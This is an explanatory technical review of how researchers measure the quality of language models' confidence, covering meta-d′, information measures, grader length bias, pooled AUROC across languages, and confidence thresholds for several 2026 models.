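Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. A researcher finds it by fitting the signal detection model to the numbers of right and wrong answers at each rating. Since d′ and meta-d′ have the same unit, meta-d′ divided by d′, called the M-ratio, measures efficiency. If a person has a d′ of 2 but their ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.4, the M-ratio is 0.7.

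A simpler measure, type 2 d′, applies the formula for d′ to the shares of right and wrong answers that get high confidence. Park and colleagues use it, and Dai and Wang's calculation in their tests of confidence scales has the same form, although they call it meta-d′. Fleming and Lau consider the measure problematic because it assumes that confidence is normally distributed with equal spread for right and wrong answers, which is false if the evidence meets that assumption. The ideal observer with a d′ of 2 has a type 2 d′ of 1.12 if it rates 76% of its answers "high" and 1.42 if it rates 31% that way, although its evidence is the same.

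Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, recommend meta-d′ for language models wherever the task allows it. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three tasks, each with two possible answers, and asked for confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. The models had to tell positive sentences from negative ones, spoken sentences from written ones, and intact sentences from ones that might be missing a "the". Each model labeled 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others.

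| Model and task | d′ | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5, spoken or written | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5, missing "the" | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek, positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Mistral, spoken or written | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

GPT-5's AUROC rose and fell with its d′, while its M-ratio did not differ significantly between tasks. In the last two rows, DeepSeek has the higher AUROC, but Mistral has the higher M-ratio, which means it makes better use of the evidence it has.

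Accuracy explains only part of this reversal. By the formula above, ideal observers with DeepSeek's and Mistral's meta-d′ values, 2.25 and 1.77, would have AUROCs of about 0.83 and 0.77 on a continuous confidence scale. The measured AUROC gap is more than twice as large. A likely reason is that the models used the full five-point scale only in the first task, so Mistral's ratings had more ties. Meta-d′ corrects for coarse ratings as well as for accuracy, which helps when measuring efficiency, but a system that sets a threshold on those ratings still has to deal with the ties.

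The M-ratio isn't fully independent of accuracy either, as Servajean and Servajean acknowledge. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures on human data and found that many depended strongly on task performance. He concludes that no measure is perfect.

### Why open questions need another approach

Meta-d′ requires a choice between two alternatives. A model that answers "Which city does David Soul come from?" makes no such choice, so d′ has no two kinds of question whose evidence it could compare. Cacioli (2026) explains in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that if a researcher uses "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives anyway, d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of correctness and confidence. Their ratio, the M-ratio, is then close to 1 by construction. An earlier version of his study made this mistake, and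 he writes that replacing the M-ratio reversed its comparison between models.

Servajean and Servajean write that researchers can apply meta-d′ to open questions by relabeling answers in this way, but that some of its assumptions may then fail. Cacioli's objection is stronger, because a ratio that is always close to 1 can't measure efficiency even if the assumptions hold.

A researcher comparing versions of the same model can avoid the problem by keeping accuracy constant. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini on its own most common answer to each question and a confidence based on how often answers with that level of agreement were right. On new questions from the three training datasets, AUROC rose by 0.17 on average. Accuracy rose by only one percentage point, which could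 be due to chance, so higher accuracy can't explain the improved ordering.

The improvement was specific to the training format. Steyvers and colleagues trained another copy of the model to choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. This training did not improve the AUROC of its numerical confidence, although both tasks require the model to rank questions by difficulty.

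### Measuring information about correctness

Different models rarely have the same accuracy. To compare them, Cacioli uses a measure from Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*:

normalized information = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

The entropy H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before one sees its confidence. If a share p of answers is right, H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), measured in bits. The mutual information I is the average reduction in this uncertainty from knowing the confidence. The ratio I/H is 0 if confidence gives no information about correctness and 1 if it fully determines whether the answer is right.

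In the opening example, four of the eight answers are right, so the entropy H is 1 bit. If A to D count as "high" confidence and E to H as "low", three of the four high-confidence answers are right and one of the four low-confidence answers is. The remaining uncertainty is 0.81 bits in each group. The information is therefore 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits, and the ratio is 0.19.

With so few answers, most of that is due to chance. Shuffling the confidences at random would still give an average ratio of 0.11, because in almost half of the shuffles one group would get more right answers than the other. Cacioli therefore shuffles the confidences 2,000 times and subtracts the information expected by chance. In the example this leaves 0.07.

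The result also depends on the number of groups. With four groups of two, the uncorrected ratio in the example is 0.50. Dayan considers this sensitivity desirable, since someone who can accurately distinguish more levels of confidence gives more information. But as with ECE, values are comparable only if the grouping is the same.

Mutual information ignores direction. If a model gave high confidence to its wrong answers and low confidence to its right ones, the ratio would be the same as if it did the opposite. The ratio can therefore serve as a proxy for ordering only if accuracy rises with confidence. Cacioli checked this by dividing the answers into four groups by confidence, and accuracy rose from each group to the next for every model and dataset.

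Dividing by the entropy doesn't fully separate second-order sensitivity from accuracy. For an ideal observer with continuous confidence in a two-choice task, the ratio rises from about 0.06 at a d′ of 1 to about 0.19 at a d′ of 2. Dayan offers a second version that divides by the information an ideal observer with the same d′ would have, but it also requires a two-choice task.

### Four models and 224,000 answers

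Cacioli tested four open models: Llama-3 8B base, Llama-3 8B instruction-tuned, Mistral 7B and Gemma-2 9B. Each answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions at seven sampling temperatures, giving 224,000 answers. The confidence score was the mean log probability of the answer's tokens. He divided these scores into eight groups to compute the information.

The table gives the results at a temperature of 1. Arrows point from the values in the study's previous version to those in the July 2026 version, which corrects the grading.

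| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | Information, TriviaQA | Information, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 base | 42.8% → 47.8% | 0.839 → 0.847 | 0.292 → 0.300 | 0.140 → 0.145 |
| Mistral | 42.7% → 56.0% | 0.855 → 0.792 | 0.328 → 0.206 | 0.243 → 0.085 |
| Llama-3 instruct | 54.3% → 58.4% | 0.831 → 0.833 | 0.276 → 0.263 | 0.192 → 0.157 |
| Gemma-2 | 60.0% → 62.7% | 0.747 → 0.760 | 0.143 → 0.151 | 0.108 → 0.108 |

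On the corrected TriviaQA labels, AUROC ranges from 0.76 to 0.85, and the information measure varies almost twofold, from 0.151 to 0.300. The two measures rank the models identically on both datasets.

### The grader that missed long answers

The previous version reported that the less accurate a model was on TriviaQA, the more informative its confidence was, with a rank correlation of −1.

The automated grader was largely responsible. It accepted an answer only if the spelling was at least 85% similar to an accepted name. If the accepted name is "Paris" and the model replies "The capital of France is Paris", the similarity is only 29%, so the reply is marked wrong. Cacioli compared the grades with 1,200 human judgments and found that the grader had marked wrong 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. Reply length varied greatly between models, and Mistral's replies were the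 longest.

Cacioli's correction also accepts any reply that contains a complete accepted name. Agreement with the human judgments rose from 0.76 to 0.86, and the new rule wrongly accepted only 1.4% of answers. Mistral gained 13 percentage points of accuracy and fell from first to third of four in informativeness on TriviaQA. The correlation between accuracy and informativeness weakened from −1 to −0.8 on TriviaQA and was exactly 0 on Natural Questions.

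The original finding was fragile even without the grading error. Mistral's accuracy was only 0.1 percentage points lower than the Llama-3 base model's, a difference of about five questions, and reversing their order would have broken the perfect correlation. With four models, a correlation of −0.8 or lower arises by chance one time in six, so the corrected TriviaQA result is weak evidence of an inverse relation.

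The text of the corrected version wrongly describes Gemma-2 as the least informative model on both datasets. The table gives Mistral the lowest value on Natural Questions, so Mistral fell from first place to last there, an even larger change than on TriviaQA.

Some results held after the correction. Confidence was least informative in science and technology for all four models. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 lowered accuracy but barely changed the information measure for three of the four.

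The models with more informative confidence also gained more from abstaining. When each model kept only the more confident half of its answers, accuracy rose by 26 percentage points for the Llama-3 base model, 24 for the instruct version and 17 for Gemma-2. The Llama-3 instruct model reached 82.8% on that half, ahead of Gemma-2's 80.1%, although Gemma-2 was more accurate overall.

Cacioli reports that the information measure ranks the models in exactly the same order as this gain does, and argues that accuracy matters less here because he measures each gain within a single model. But accuracy still limits how much a model can gain. With perfect ordering, the Llama-3 base model could have gained 48 points and the instruct version 42. The base model achieved 55% of its possible gain and the instruct version 59%, so the base model ranks higher by points gained and the instruct version ranks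 higher by share of the possible gain.

### How grading errors create or hide ordering

Correcting the grading errors lowered Mistral's AUROC from 0.855 to 0.792. Random errors would have pulled the AUROC towards 0.5, so correcting them should have raised it. The drop shows that the errors were related to Mistral's confidence. The correct answers that the grader marked wrong must have tended to have low confidence, which made low confidence look like a better sign of error than it was.

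Suppose a model gives six short replies with confidence 0.9 and six long ones with confidence 0.6, and four replies in each group are right. Confidence is unrelated to correctness, so the AUROC is 0.5. If the grader marks every long reply wrong, the AUROC rises to 0.88.

The same grader can also hide a real ordering. Suppose four long replies with confidence 0.9 are all right, and four of eight short replies with confidence 0.6 are right. The AUROC is 0.75. If the grader marks all four long replies wrong, the AUROC falls to 0.25, which falsely suggests that higher confidence goes with worse answers.

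Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, analyze both kinds of error. If grading errors are unrelated to confidence among answers that are truly right, and likewise among those that are truly wrong, their formula simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (r + w − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

where r is the share of answers graded right that really are right, and w is the share of answers graded wrong that really are wrong. With r = 0.95 and w = 0.75, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.71. All confidence scores for the same answers shrink by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same as long as r + w is greater than 1.

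This reassurance doesn't apply to comparisons between models, because r and w can differ from one model to another. Suppose one model has a true AUROC of 0.80 and another 0.75, with r = 0.95 for both. If w is 0.60 for the first and 0.95 for the second, the measured values are 0.67 and 0.73, so the worse model looks better. This risk remains in Cacioli's corrected results. In a further check of 630 answers from seven models, 18.4% of those the corrected grader rejected were right, and this share differed between models by a factor of up to 2.4.

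### Length bias in the evaluation of confidence scores

Santilli and colleagues found that answer length also distorts comparisons between confidence scores for the same model. They tested eight scores with seven graders, using four models of about 7 billion parameters and four question-answering datasets. An answer's probability falls with every added token, and the usual version of the Rouge-L grade falls when an answer contains extra words. Short answers therefore tend to get both high confidence and high grades, whether or not they are right.

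To show the effect, Santilli and colleagues included reply length among the confidence scores they tested. Length was competitive with real scores when the grader measured overlap in wording or similarity between numerical representations of the texts, but it came last when language models did the grading.

This casts some doubt on the rank-calibration results of 2024, in which answer probability had the lowest error for GPT-3.5 on all four datasets. Huang and colleagues graded those answers with Rouge-L, so a shared dependence on length may explain part of the result. That dependence would also fit the sharp rise in the error of answer probability on TriviaQA when they switched to another grading method, though they did not test length as a cause.

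Santilli and colleagues compared the graders with human judgments of 450 answers, each labeled by four people. Language models used as graders agreed most with the human judgments and showed the least length bias. A version of Rouge-L that checks only how much of the reference appears in the reply came next. It doesn't penalize long replies, but it can give full credit to a reply that lists several wrong answers alongside the right one. Cacioli's corrected rule has the same weakness in principle, although the 1.4% rate of wrongly accepted answers suggests it rarely mattered in his data.

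Language models used as graders can introduce their own biases. If the same model grades the answers and supplies the confidence score, its mistakes may affect both, and a confident writing style could raise both the grade and the stated confidence. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend checking such a grader against human judgments before using it on a new task. An overall agreement figure isn't enough for comparing models, because it wouldn't show that the grader rejects twice as many correct answers from one model as from another.

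## Equal difficulty across languages: when pooled ordering misleads

Differences in accuracy also complicate comparisons between groups of questions, such as the same test in several languages. If a researcher pools all the answers, the AUROC includes comparisons between answers in different languages, which can raise or lower it.

### What a pooled AUROC combines

Suppose a model gives one right and one wrong answer in each of two languages. In language A, the right answer has a confidence of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.5. In language B, the right answer has 0.9 and the wrong one 0.8. As in the earlier example with two questions, the AUROC is 1 within each language but 0.75 for the pool, because one of the four right-wrong pairs is reversed. The right answer in A has lower confidence than the wrong answer in B.

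Pooling can also make the ordering look better than it is. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions with confidence 0.9 and gets 90 right, and answers 100 hard questions with confidence 0.3 and gets 10 right. Every answer within a group has the same confidence, so each group has an AUROC of 0.5. The pool contains 10,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 8,100 of these pairs, and another 1,800 are ties, which count as half, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90.

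Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the pooled figure as a weighted average:

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC of same-group pairs + (1 − λ) × AUROC of cross-group pairs

where λ is the share of right-wrong pairs in which both answers come from the same group. For languages A and B this gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. For the easy and hard questions it gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.99 = 0.90. A group can also be a single question with several answers, the case that Zhou and colleagues examined.

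The same problem occurs with medical tests whose readings differ between hospitals. Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, simulated a test that was equally accurate at two study centres but gave higher readings at one of them. When half of the people at each centre had the disease, pooling the data made the test look less accurate than it was. When 83% of people had the disease at the centre with higher readings and 36% had it at the other, pooling made the test look more accurate than it was.

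### A test in 16 African languages

A model's confidence may have a lower AUROC in one language than in another because the confidence is less informative in that language, or because the questions are harder for the model there. Confidence often ranks answers to hard questions poorly in any language. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) tried to separate these two explanations by comparing English with 16 African languages, including Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, Amharic and Zulu.

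The main analyses use seven open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Aya families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, all far less capable than today's frontier models. The main test, AfriMMLU, has 500 four-option exam questions in each language, professionally translated from the English MMLU. The confidence score is the probability the model gives to the letter of its chosen option, after the four letters' probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Each model answered every question four times with the options in rotated order, so that a preference for one position would average out.

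The models answered 68.9% of the questions correctly in English and 35.4% in the African languages. AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Randomly discarding correct English answers until the accuracies matched left the AUROC gap unchanged. AUROC depends on how confidence is distributed among correct answers and among wrong ones, and random discarding doesn't change either distribution. Any adjustment for difficulty therefore has to depend on which questions the comparison includes.

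Grimbly used two difficulty scores, both based on English answers. One is the share of up to 5,226 models from a public leaderboard that got the question wrong. The other is based on the errors of every model in the study except the one being evaluated, so that a model's own mistakes don't affect the score. The second score predicts a model's errors better, with an average rank correlation of 0.74 compared with 0.62, but it may overcorrect because related models make similar mistakes, and seven of the ten models in the wider study are Qwen models.

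The table gives African minus English AUROC under each comparison:

| Comparison | Difficulty from leaderboard models | Difficulty from other models in the study |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | −0.216 | −0.216 |
| All African answers, hardest English questions only, at equal accuracy | +0.015 | +0.024 |
| Those hardest questions in both languages | −0.046 | −0.062 |
| All questions, with more weight on hard English ones until accuracy matches | −0.001 | −0.048 |
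| Equal English difficulty, by tenths | −0.191 | −0.157 |

Restricting English to its hardest questions to match accuracy removes the gap, but it makes the comparison uneven. The African-language answers still cover the whole range of difficulty, so their AUROC can benefit from differences in confidence between easy and hard questions, while the English answers have lost most of that range. On the hardest tenth of questions by leaderboard score, English AUROC is only 0.54. When the same hard questions are used in both languages, a small gap in favour of English returns.

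### Comparing answers within tenths of equal difficulty

The last row of the table comes from a comparison that keeps all the questions but prevents confidence from gaining much by telling easy ones from hard ones:

1. Sort the questions by their difficulty in English and divide them into ten groups of equal size.
2. Within each tenth, compute one AUROC for the model's English answers and another for its answers in the African languages.
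3. Average the ten values for each side and subtract. If a model gets every English question in a tenth right, leave that tenth out, because it has no English AUROC.

In the example with easy and hard questions, suppose English confidence only reflects whether a question is easy or hard, and confidence in another language carries no information. The raw AUROCs would be 0.90 for English and 0.50 for the other language. Comparing within each level of difficulty would remove the entire gap, because both AUROCs would then be 0.50.

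In the study, most of the gap remained. It fell from 0.216 to 0.191 with the leaderboard score and to 0.157 with the other score. Different ways of weighting the tenths gave gaps of 0.116 to 0.196, or 54% to 91% of the original. English confidence was therefore better at separating right from wrong answers even among questions of similar English difficulty.

The African side of this calculation still pools 16 languages, which could introduce the problem the calculation is meant to avoid. The effect is probably small, because in the wider set of ten models the raw gap was 0.219 when Grimbly pooled the languages and 0.221 or 0.222 when he compared them one by one.

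### Why lower accuracy may explain the rest

A question's difficulty in English isn't the same as its difficulty in Swahili or Hausa. In the easiest four tenths of questions, accuracy was 46 to 56 percentage points lower in the African languages than in English. Across models and tenths, the difference in AUROC had a correlation of 0.86 with the difference in accuracy, and it was near zero where the accuracies were equal. But where the accuracies were close, both AUROCs were near chance, so these cases can't show whether confidence would work equally well at higher accuracy. Grimbly concludes that the remaining gap could come from weaker confidence or from harder questions.

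Harder questions alone could produce an AUROC difference about as large as the measured one, even if confidence works equally well at both accuracy levels. Suppose a model has learned the answers to some four-option questions, picks at random on the rest, and is always more confident in the learned answers. To get 35.4% right, it must have learned 14% of the answers. About 61% of its right answers are then lucky guesses, which confidence can't distinguish from wrong ones, and its AUROC is 0.39 + 0.61 / 2 = 0.70. At 68.9% accuracy, only 15% of the right answers are lucky guesses, and the AUROC is 0.92. The random-discard control doesn't rule out this explanation, because it removes learned and guessed answers in the same proportion.

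Other results in the study fit this account. Across 287 combinations of model and language, AUROC rose with accuracy along the same curve in English and the African languages. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages. The AUROC gap was wider at 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion. Machine-translating the African-language questions into English raised accuracy by 9 points and AUROC by 0.06, and closed about a quarter of the gap at equal English difficulty.

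But accuracy doesn't always determine AUROC. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) compared six subject areas of MMLU across 33 frontier models and found a within-model correlation of 0.01 between a subject area's accuracy and its AUROC. The shared curve in the African study may therefore depend on the study's wide range of accuracies, much of it close to guessing.

Translation also affects difficulty. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, gave 25 models both human and AI translations of the same English questions. Accuracy was higher on the AI translations in all 23 combinations of test and language. On a reading test in Tamil, accuracy was 15.3 points lower than in English with human translations, but only 6.2 points lower with AI ones. The gap between languages could therefore look smaller on a benchmark translated by AI than on one translated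 by humans.

### Calibration and abstention

Calibration depends even more on the choice of English questions. The seven models' ECE in the African languages was 0.19 higher than in English when all questions were included. It was 0.09 lower than their ECE on the hardest English questions, because they answered many of those confidently but wrongly. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) reports similar reversals between models after controlling for accuracy.

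Verbalised confidence was worse in the African languages than in English on both standards. Its ECE was 0.56 in the African languages and 0.23 in English, and its AUROC was 0.54 compared with 0.71. Token probability had an ECE of 0.43 in the African languages and 0.23 in English.

Grimbly measured the share of African-language questions a model could answer without exceeding its own error rate on all the English questions. The average was 7.6% (95% interval 5.1% to 10.4%), and Swahili, the best of the 16 languages, reached only about 20%. If confidence had ordered the same answers perfectly, the average would have been 50.8%, so low accuracy and poor ordering each caused roughly half of the shortfall from 100%.

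Even the 7.6% of answers that meet this standard may be wrong about three times in ten, because the models were wrong on 31% of the English questions on average. The 7.6% figure is also optimistic, because the thresholds were chosen on the same answers used to measure it.

Platt scaling lowered the African ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05, but coverage on the held-out questions stayed at 7.5% because Platt scaling doesn't change the order of the answers.

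Recent models built for such decisions lose less of the ordering. Du and colleagues tested models of 26 to 57 billion parameters that return a probability for each supplied option. The models' average AUROC was 0.895 in English and 0.853 on the same items in Tamil. But a threshold that gave 95% accuracy in English gave 90% in Tamil. Raising the Tamil threshold to restore 95% accuracy reduced coverage to 60%, compared with 85% in English.

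### Separating the languages of question, answer and verdict

In a multilingual test, the question, the model's answer, and the instruction asking the model to judge that answer can each be in a different language. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) varied the three independently. It used English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi, ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and three question sets. The confidence score compares the probabilities of "True" and "False" when the model is asked whether its answer is correct. Each answer stayed the same while the language of the instruction changed, so that change could affect confidence but not accuracy.

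On the two sets with free-text answers, AUROC was about 0.02 to 0.03 higher when the answer was in the same language as the question or the judging instruction. Matching the languages did not improve calibration. Changing only the language of the judging instruction moved average ECE by up to 0.04 but average AUROC by at most 0.02.

These effects are small compared with the gap of 0.22 in the African study, and on multiple-choice questions the benefit of matching languages was four to six times smaller still. Having the question and the judging instruction in the same language had no detectable effect on AUROC. The language mismatch caused by Grimbly's English-only instructions is therefore unlikely to explain much of his gap. The comparison is indirect because Yeom and colleagues tested no African languages and used a different confidence score.

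Pooling also exaggerated one of Yeom and colleagues' own results. One of their question sets covers facts tied to a particular language, such as Korean history. AUROC was 0.797 when the question and answer were both in that language, and 0.823 when both were in the same one of the other five languages. The second figure pools answers from those five languages. It fell to 0.805 when Yeom and colleagues computed AUROC separately for each language combination and averaged the results, so about two thirds of the other languages' apparent advantage came from pooling.

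### Matching the figure to the decision

A pooled AUROC suits a system that applies one threshold to everything it receives, provided the test has the same mix of groups as the real workload. In the example with easy and hard questions, a team that can review half of the answers should review all the hard ones. The easy answers, released without review, would be 90% accurate, compared with 50% for all answers. The pooled AUROC of 0.90 reflects this benefit, but the within-group AUROC of 0.50 does not.

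If the system can set a separate threshold for each group, the within-group figure is more relevant. A common threshold of 0.7 releases both answers in language B, including the wrong one, and neither in language A. Thresholds of 0.55 for A and 0.85 for B release exactly the two right answers. The adjusted curve that Janes and colleagues propose also describes a test with group-specific thresholds.

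Within-group figures also show whether confidence is equally informative for speakers of different languages, and whether it separates right answers from wrong ones within a group or only identifies hard groups. But equal within-group AUROCs don't guarantee fair treatment under a common threshold. Languages A and B both have an AUROC of 1, yet the right answer in A ranks below the wrong one in B.

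Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, therefore measure cross-group pairs in each direction. They trained a model on US criminal records to predict who would not reoffend. It ranked a Black defendant who did not reoffend above a white defendant who reoffended only 60% of the time, but ranked a white defendant who did not reoffend above a Black defendant who reoffended 81% of the time. The within-group AUROCs, 0.74 among Black defendants and 0.70 among white defendants, might instead suggest a slight advantage for Black defendants.

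Using a single confidence threshold for all languages can disadvantage speakers of some languages in the same way. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, sent 1,000 voice assistant requests, each in 51 languages, to three commercial decision models. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna correctly recognised a request for the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30. At a threshold of 0.9, only the English speaker would get an automatic reply. Among requests that a model classified correctly in both English and another language, the English version passed this threshold 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often on average.

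When Yao and colleagues fitted a separate threshold for each language to a 5% error rate, coverage in English was still 17 to 19 points higher than the average of the other languages. Translating the requests into English before classification reduced the gap to between 0.8 and 1.4 points at the common threshold of 0.9, but English still led by 7 to 14 points at a 5% error rate.

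## Frontier models in 2026: what a stated 90% means

A single confidence threshold can work as unevenly across models as it does across languages. One model may assign 0.9 confidence to only a handful of its answers, while another assigns it to almost all of them, even if both order their own answers well.

### Twelve agents and a satellite archive

In *EarthRecord*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models as agents on questions about how land has changed. The agent gets up to four decades of raw satellite data for one place, plus Python and an image viewer. It might have to work out whether a lake has shrunk or a town has grown, and it states a confidence between 0 and 1 with its answer. Each model attempted 226 answerable questions three times. The confidence results exclude runs in which the model answered "insufficient evidence".

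AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. The table shows eight of the models:

| Model | AUROC | Runs at 0.9 or more | Right among those | Runs below 0.7 | Right among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.85 | 36.5% | 99.5% | 11.7% | 67.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.84 | 4.8% | 100% | 44.3% | 77.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.79 | 1.9% | 100% | 37.4% | 79.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.79 | 54.6% | 97.6% | 4.3% | 80.8% |
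| GPT-6 Sol | 0.76 | 41.3% | 96.4% | 11.2% | 72.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.70 | 52.4% | 84.8% | 2.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.67 | 89.1% | 84.9% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 0.63 | 36.4% | 80.9% | 9.3% | 53.6% |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol have the same AUROC, but their stated confidences fall in very different parts of the scale. A threshold of 0.9 would release 55% of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers but only 2% of Opus's. A threshold of 0.7 would release about 63% of Opus's answers, and the published percentages imply that about 96% of those were right. A threshold of 0.7 for Opus is therefore roughly equivalent to 0.9 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

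Opus was right every time it stated a confidence of 0.9 or higher, but that was only about 13 runs. A model with a true accuracy of 79% would get 13 answers in a row right about one time in 20.

The models declined different questions, so their AUROCs are not strictly comparable. On questions about what is on the ground, such as forest loss or burn scars, GPT-6.1 Terra answered "insufficient evidence" in 43% of its runs and Gemini never did, so Terra's AUROC covers a more selective set of answers.

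### Why the more confident model can be the wrong choice

A system that asked both Gemini 3 Flash and Opus 5.5 and kept the answer with the higher stated confidence would nearly always keep Gemini's. Yet Gemini was right in 81% of its runs, and Opus was right in about 90% of the runs it answered. Even Gemini's answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 or more were right less often than Opus's answers overall.

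The contrast is sharper between 0.7 and 0.9, where the published figures imply that about 96% of Opus's answers were right, but only about 48% of Gemini's.

Choosing the model with the lower calibration error would not help either. With answers grouped by stated confidence into three bands (below 0.7, 0.7 to 0.9, and above 0.9), the expected calibration error (ECE) is about 0.20 for Opus and about 0.12 for Gemini. In every band, stated confidence is too low for Opus and too high for Gemini, but Opus is more accurate and its confidence ranks its answers better.

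Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, found a similar mismatch on questions about a folder of synthetic financial documents. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90 to 100 for all 123 of its answers, and 82.9% of them were right. Claude Fable 5 did so for 97 answers, and 94.8% of those were right. Within this range, GPT-5.6 Sol was less accurate but more confident, with an average confidence of 98.5 compared with Fable's 94.5. Sánchez's audit found that the grader rejected some right answers because of their wording, so the true accuracies may be higher.

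To compare two models' answers fairly, a developer has to convert each model's confidence into the accuracy observed at that confidence. A strictly increasing map can do this if the confidence score is rank-calibrated.

### When a decision needs a probability

Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one costs 9, and abstaining earns nothing. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected value of

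p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9

The expected score from answering is positive only if p is above 0.9. In general, if a right answer gains G points and a wrong one loses L, p must be above L / (G + L). If abstaining also loses points, the threshold is lower. In this example, if abstaining loses 1 point to account for a reviewer's time, answering is better whenever p is above 0.8.

Ordering alone can't locate this limit. It shows that an answer at 0.8 is more likely to be right than one at 0.7, but not whether either has a 90% chance of being right. A team that reviews a fixed share of answers doesn't need to know that chance.

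The EarthRecord figures show what happens if a developer takes the stated numbers at face value. The counts below are approximate, because they come from rounded percentages:

| Rule | Answers released | Wrong | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, 0.9 or more | 600 | 91 | −310 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.9 or more | 330 | 8 | +250 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 0.9 or more | 13 | 0 | +13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 0.7 or more | 420 | 15 | +270 |
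| Claude Opus 5.5, every answer | 670 | 67 | 0 |

With the threshold at 0.9, Gemini loses points because it is overconfident, and Opus misses most of the possible gain because it is too cautious. The last row shows why the threshold applies to each answer rather than to the average. About 90% of all Opus's answers were right, so releasing them all only breaks even. The answers below 0.7 lose about as many points as the others gain.

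### Finding the threshold with graded answers

A developer can set a threshold by grading a sample of answers and choosing the confidence above which answering is better than abstaining. The model's confidence then doesn't need to be calibrated, as long as better answers get higher confidence. The sample has to be fairly large. If 100 graded answers have about the same confidence and a true accuracy of 90%, the observed accuracy has a standard error of 3 percentage points, which makes it hard to tell 90% from 85%.

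Each model needs its own threshold. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, gave 13 decision models 1,273 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical exam questions with four options each. Decision models such as Jev return a probability for each option instead of writing a confidence in a reply. The last column applies the scoring of 1 point for a right answer and −9 for a wrong one:

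| Model | AUROC (95% interval) | Answers at 0.90 or more | Error rate among those | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.901 (0.880–0.920) | 877 | 1.71% | +727 |
| Decider V1.1 27B | 0.901 (0.879–0.922) | 963 | 3.01% | +673 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 0.895 (0.869–0.918) | 979 | 2.66% | +719 |
| Mercury Decide | 0.865 (0.839–0.889) | 1,042 | 7.39% | +272 |
| Clef | 0.865 (0.837–0.890) | 832 | 3.37% | +552 |
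| Solar Decide | 0.811 (0.782–0.840) | 1,017 | 10.82% | −83 |
| Solar Decide Flash | 0.791 (0.765–0.816) | 752 | 12.77% | −208 |
| Kev 4B | 0.784 (0.759–0.808) | 199 | 3.02% | +139 |

Mercury Decide and Clef had the same AUROC and almost the same accuracy, about 85%, but Mercury Decide's error rate on answers with a stated probability of 0.90 or more was over twice Clef's. Kev 4B was the least accurate of the 13 models, at 68%, yet its few answers above that threshold were about as reliable as Decider's. The average probability above the threshold did not reflect these differences. It was 0.982 for Jev and 0.979 for Solar Decide, while their accuracies on those answers were 98.3% and 89.2%.

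A threshold chosen this way works only if the questions the model gets in deployment resemble the graded sample. Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology*, tested models on two kinds of rheumatology questions. One set had 172 questions from Spanish specialist-training exams, in Spanish and English. The other had 52 case descriptions in English, each with up to 18 candidate diagnoses, one of them correct.

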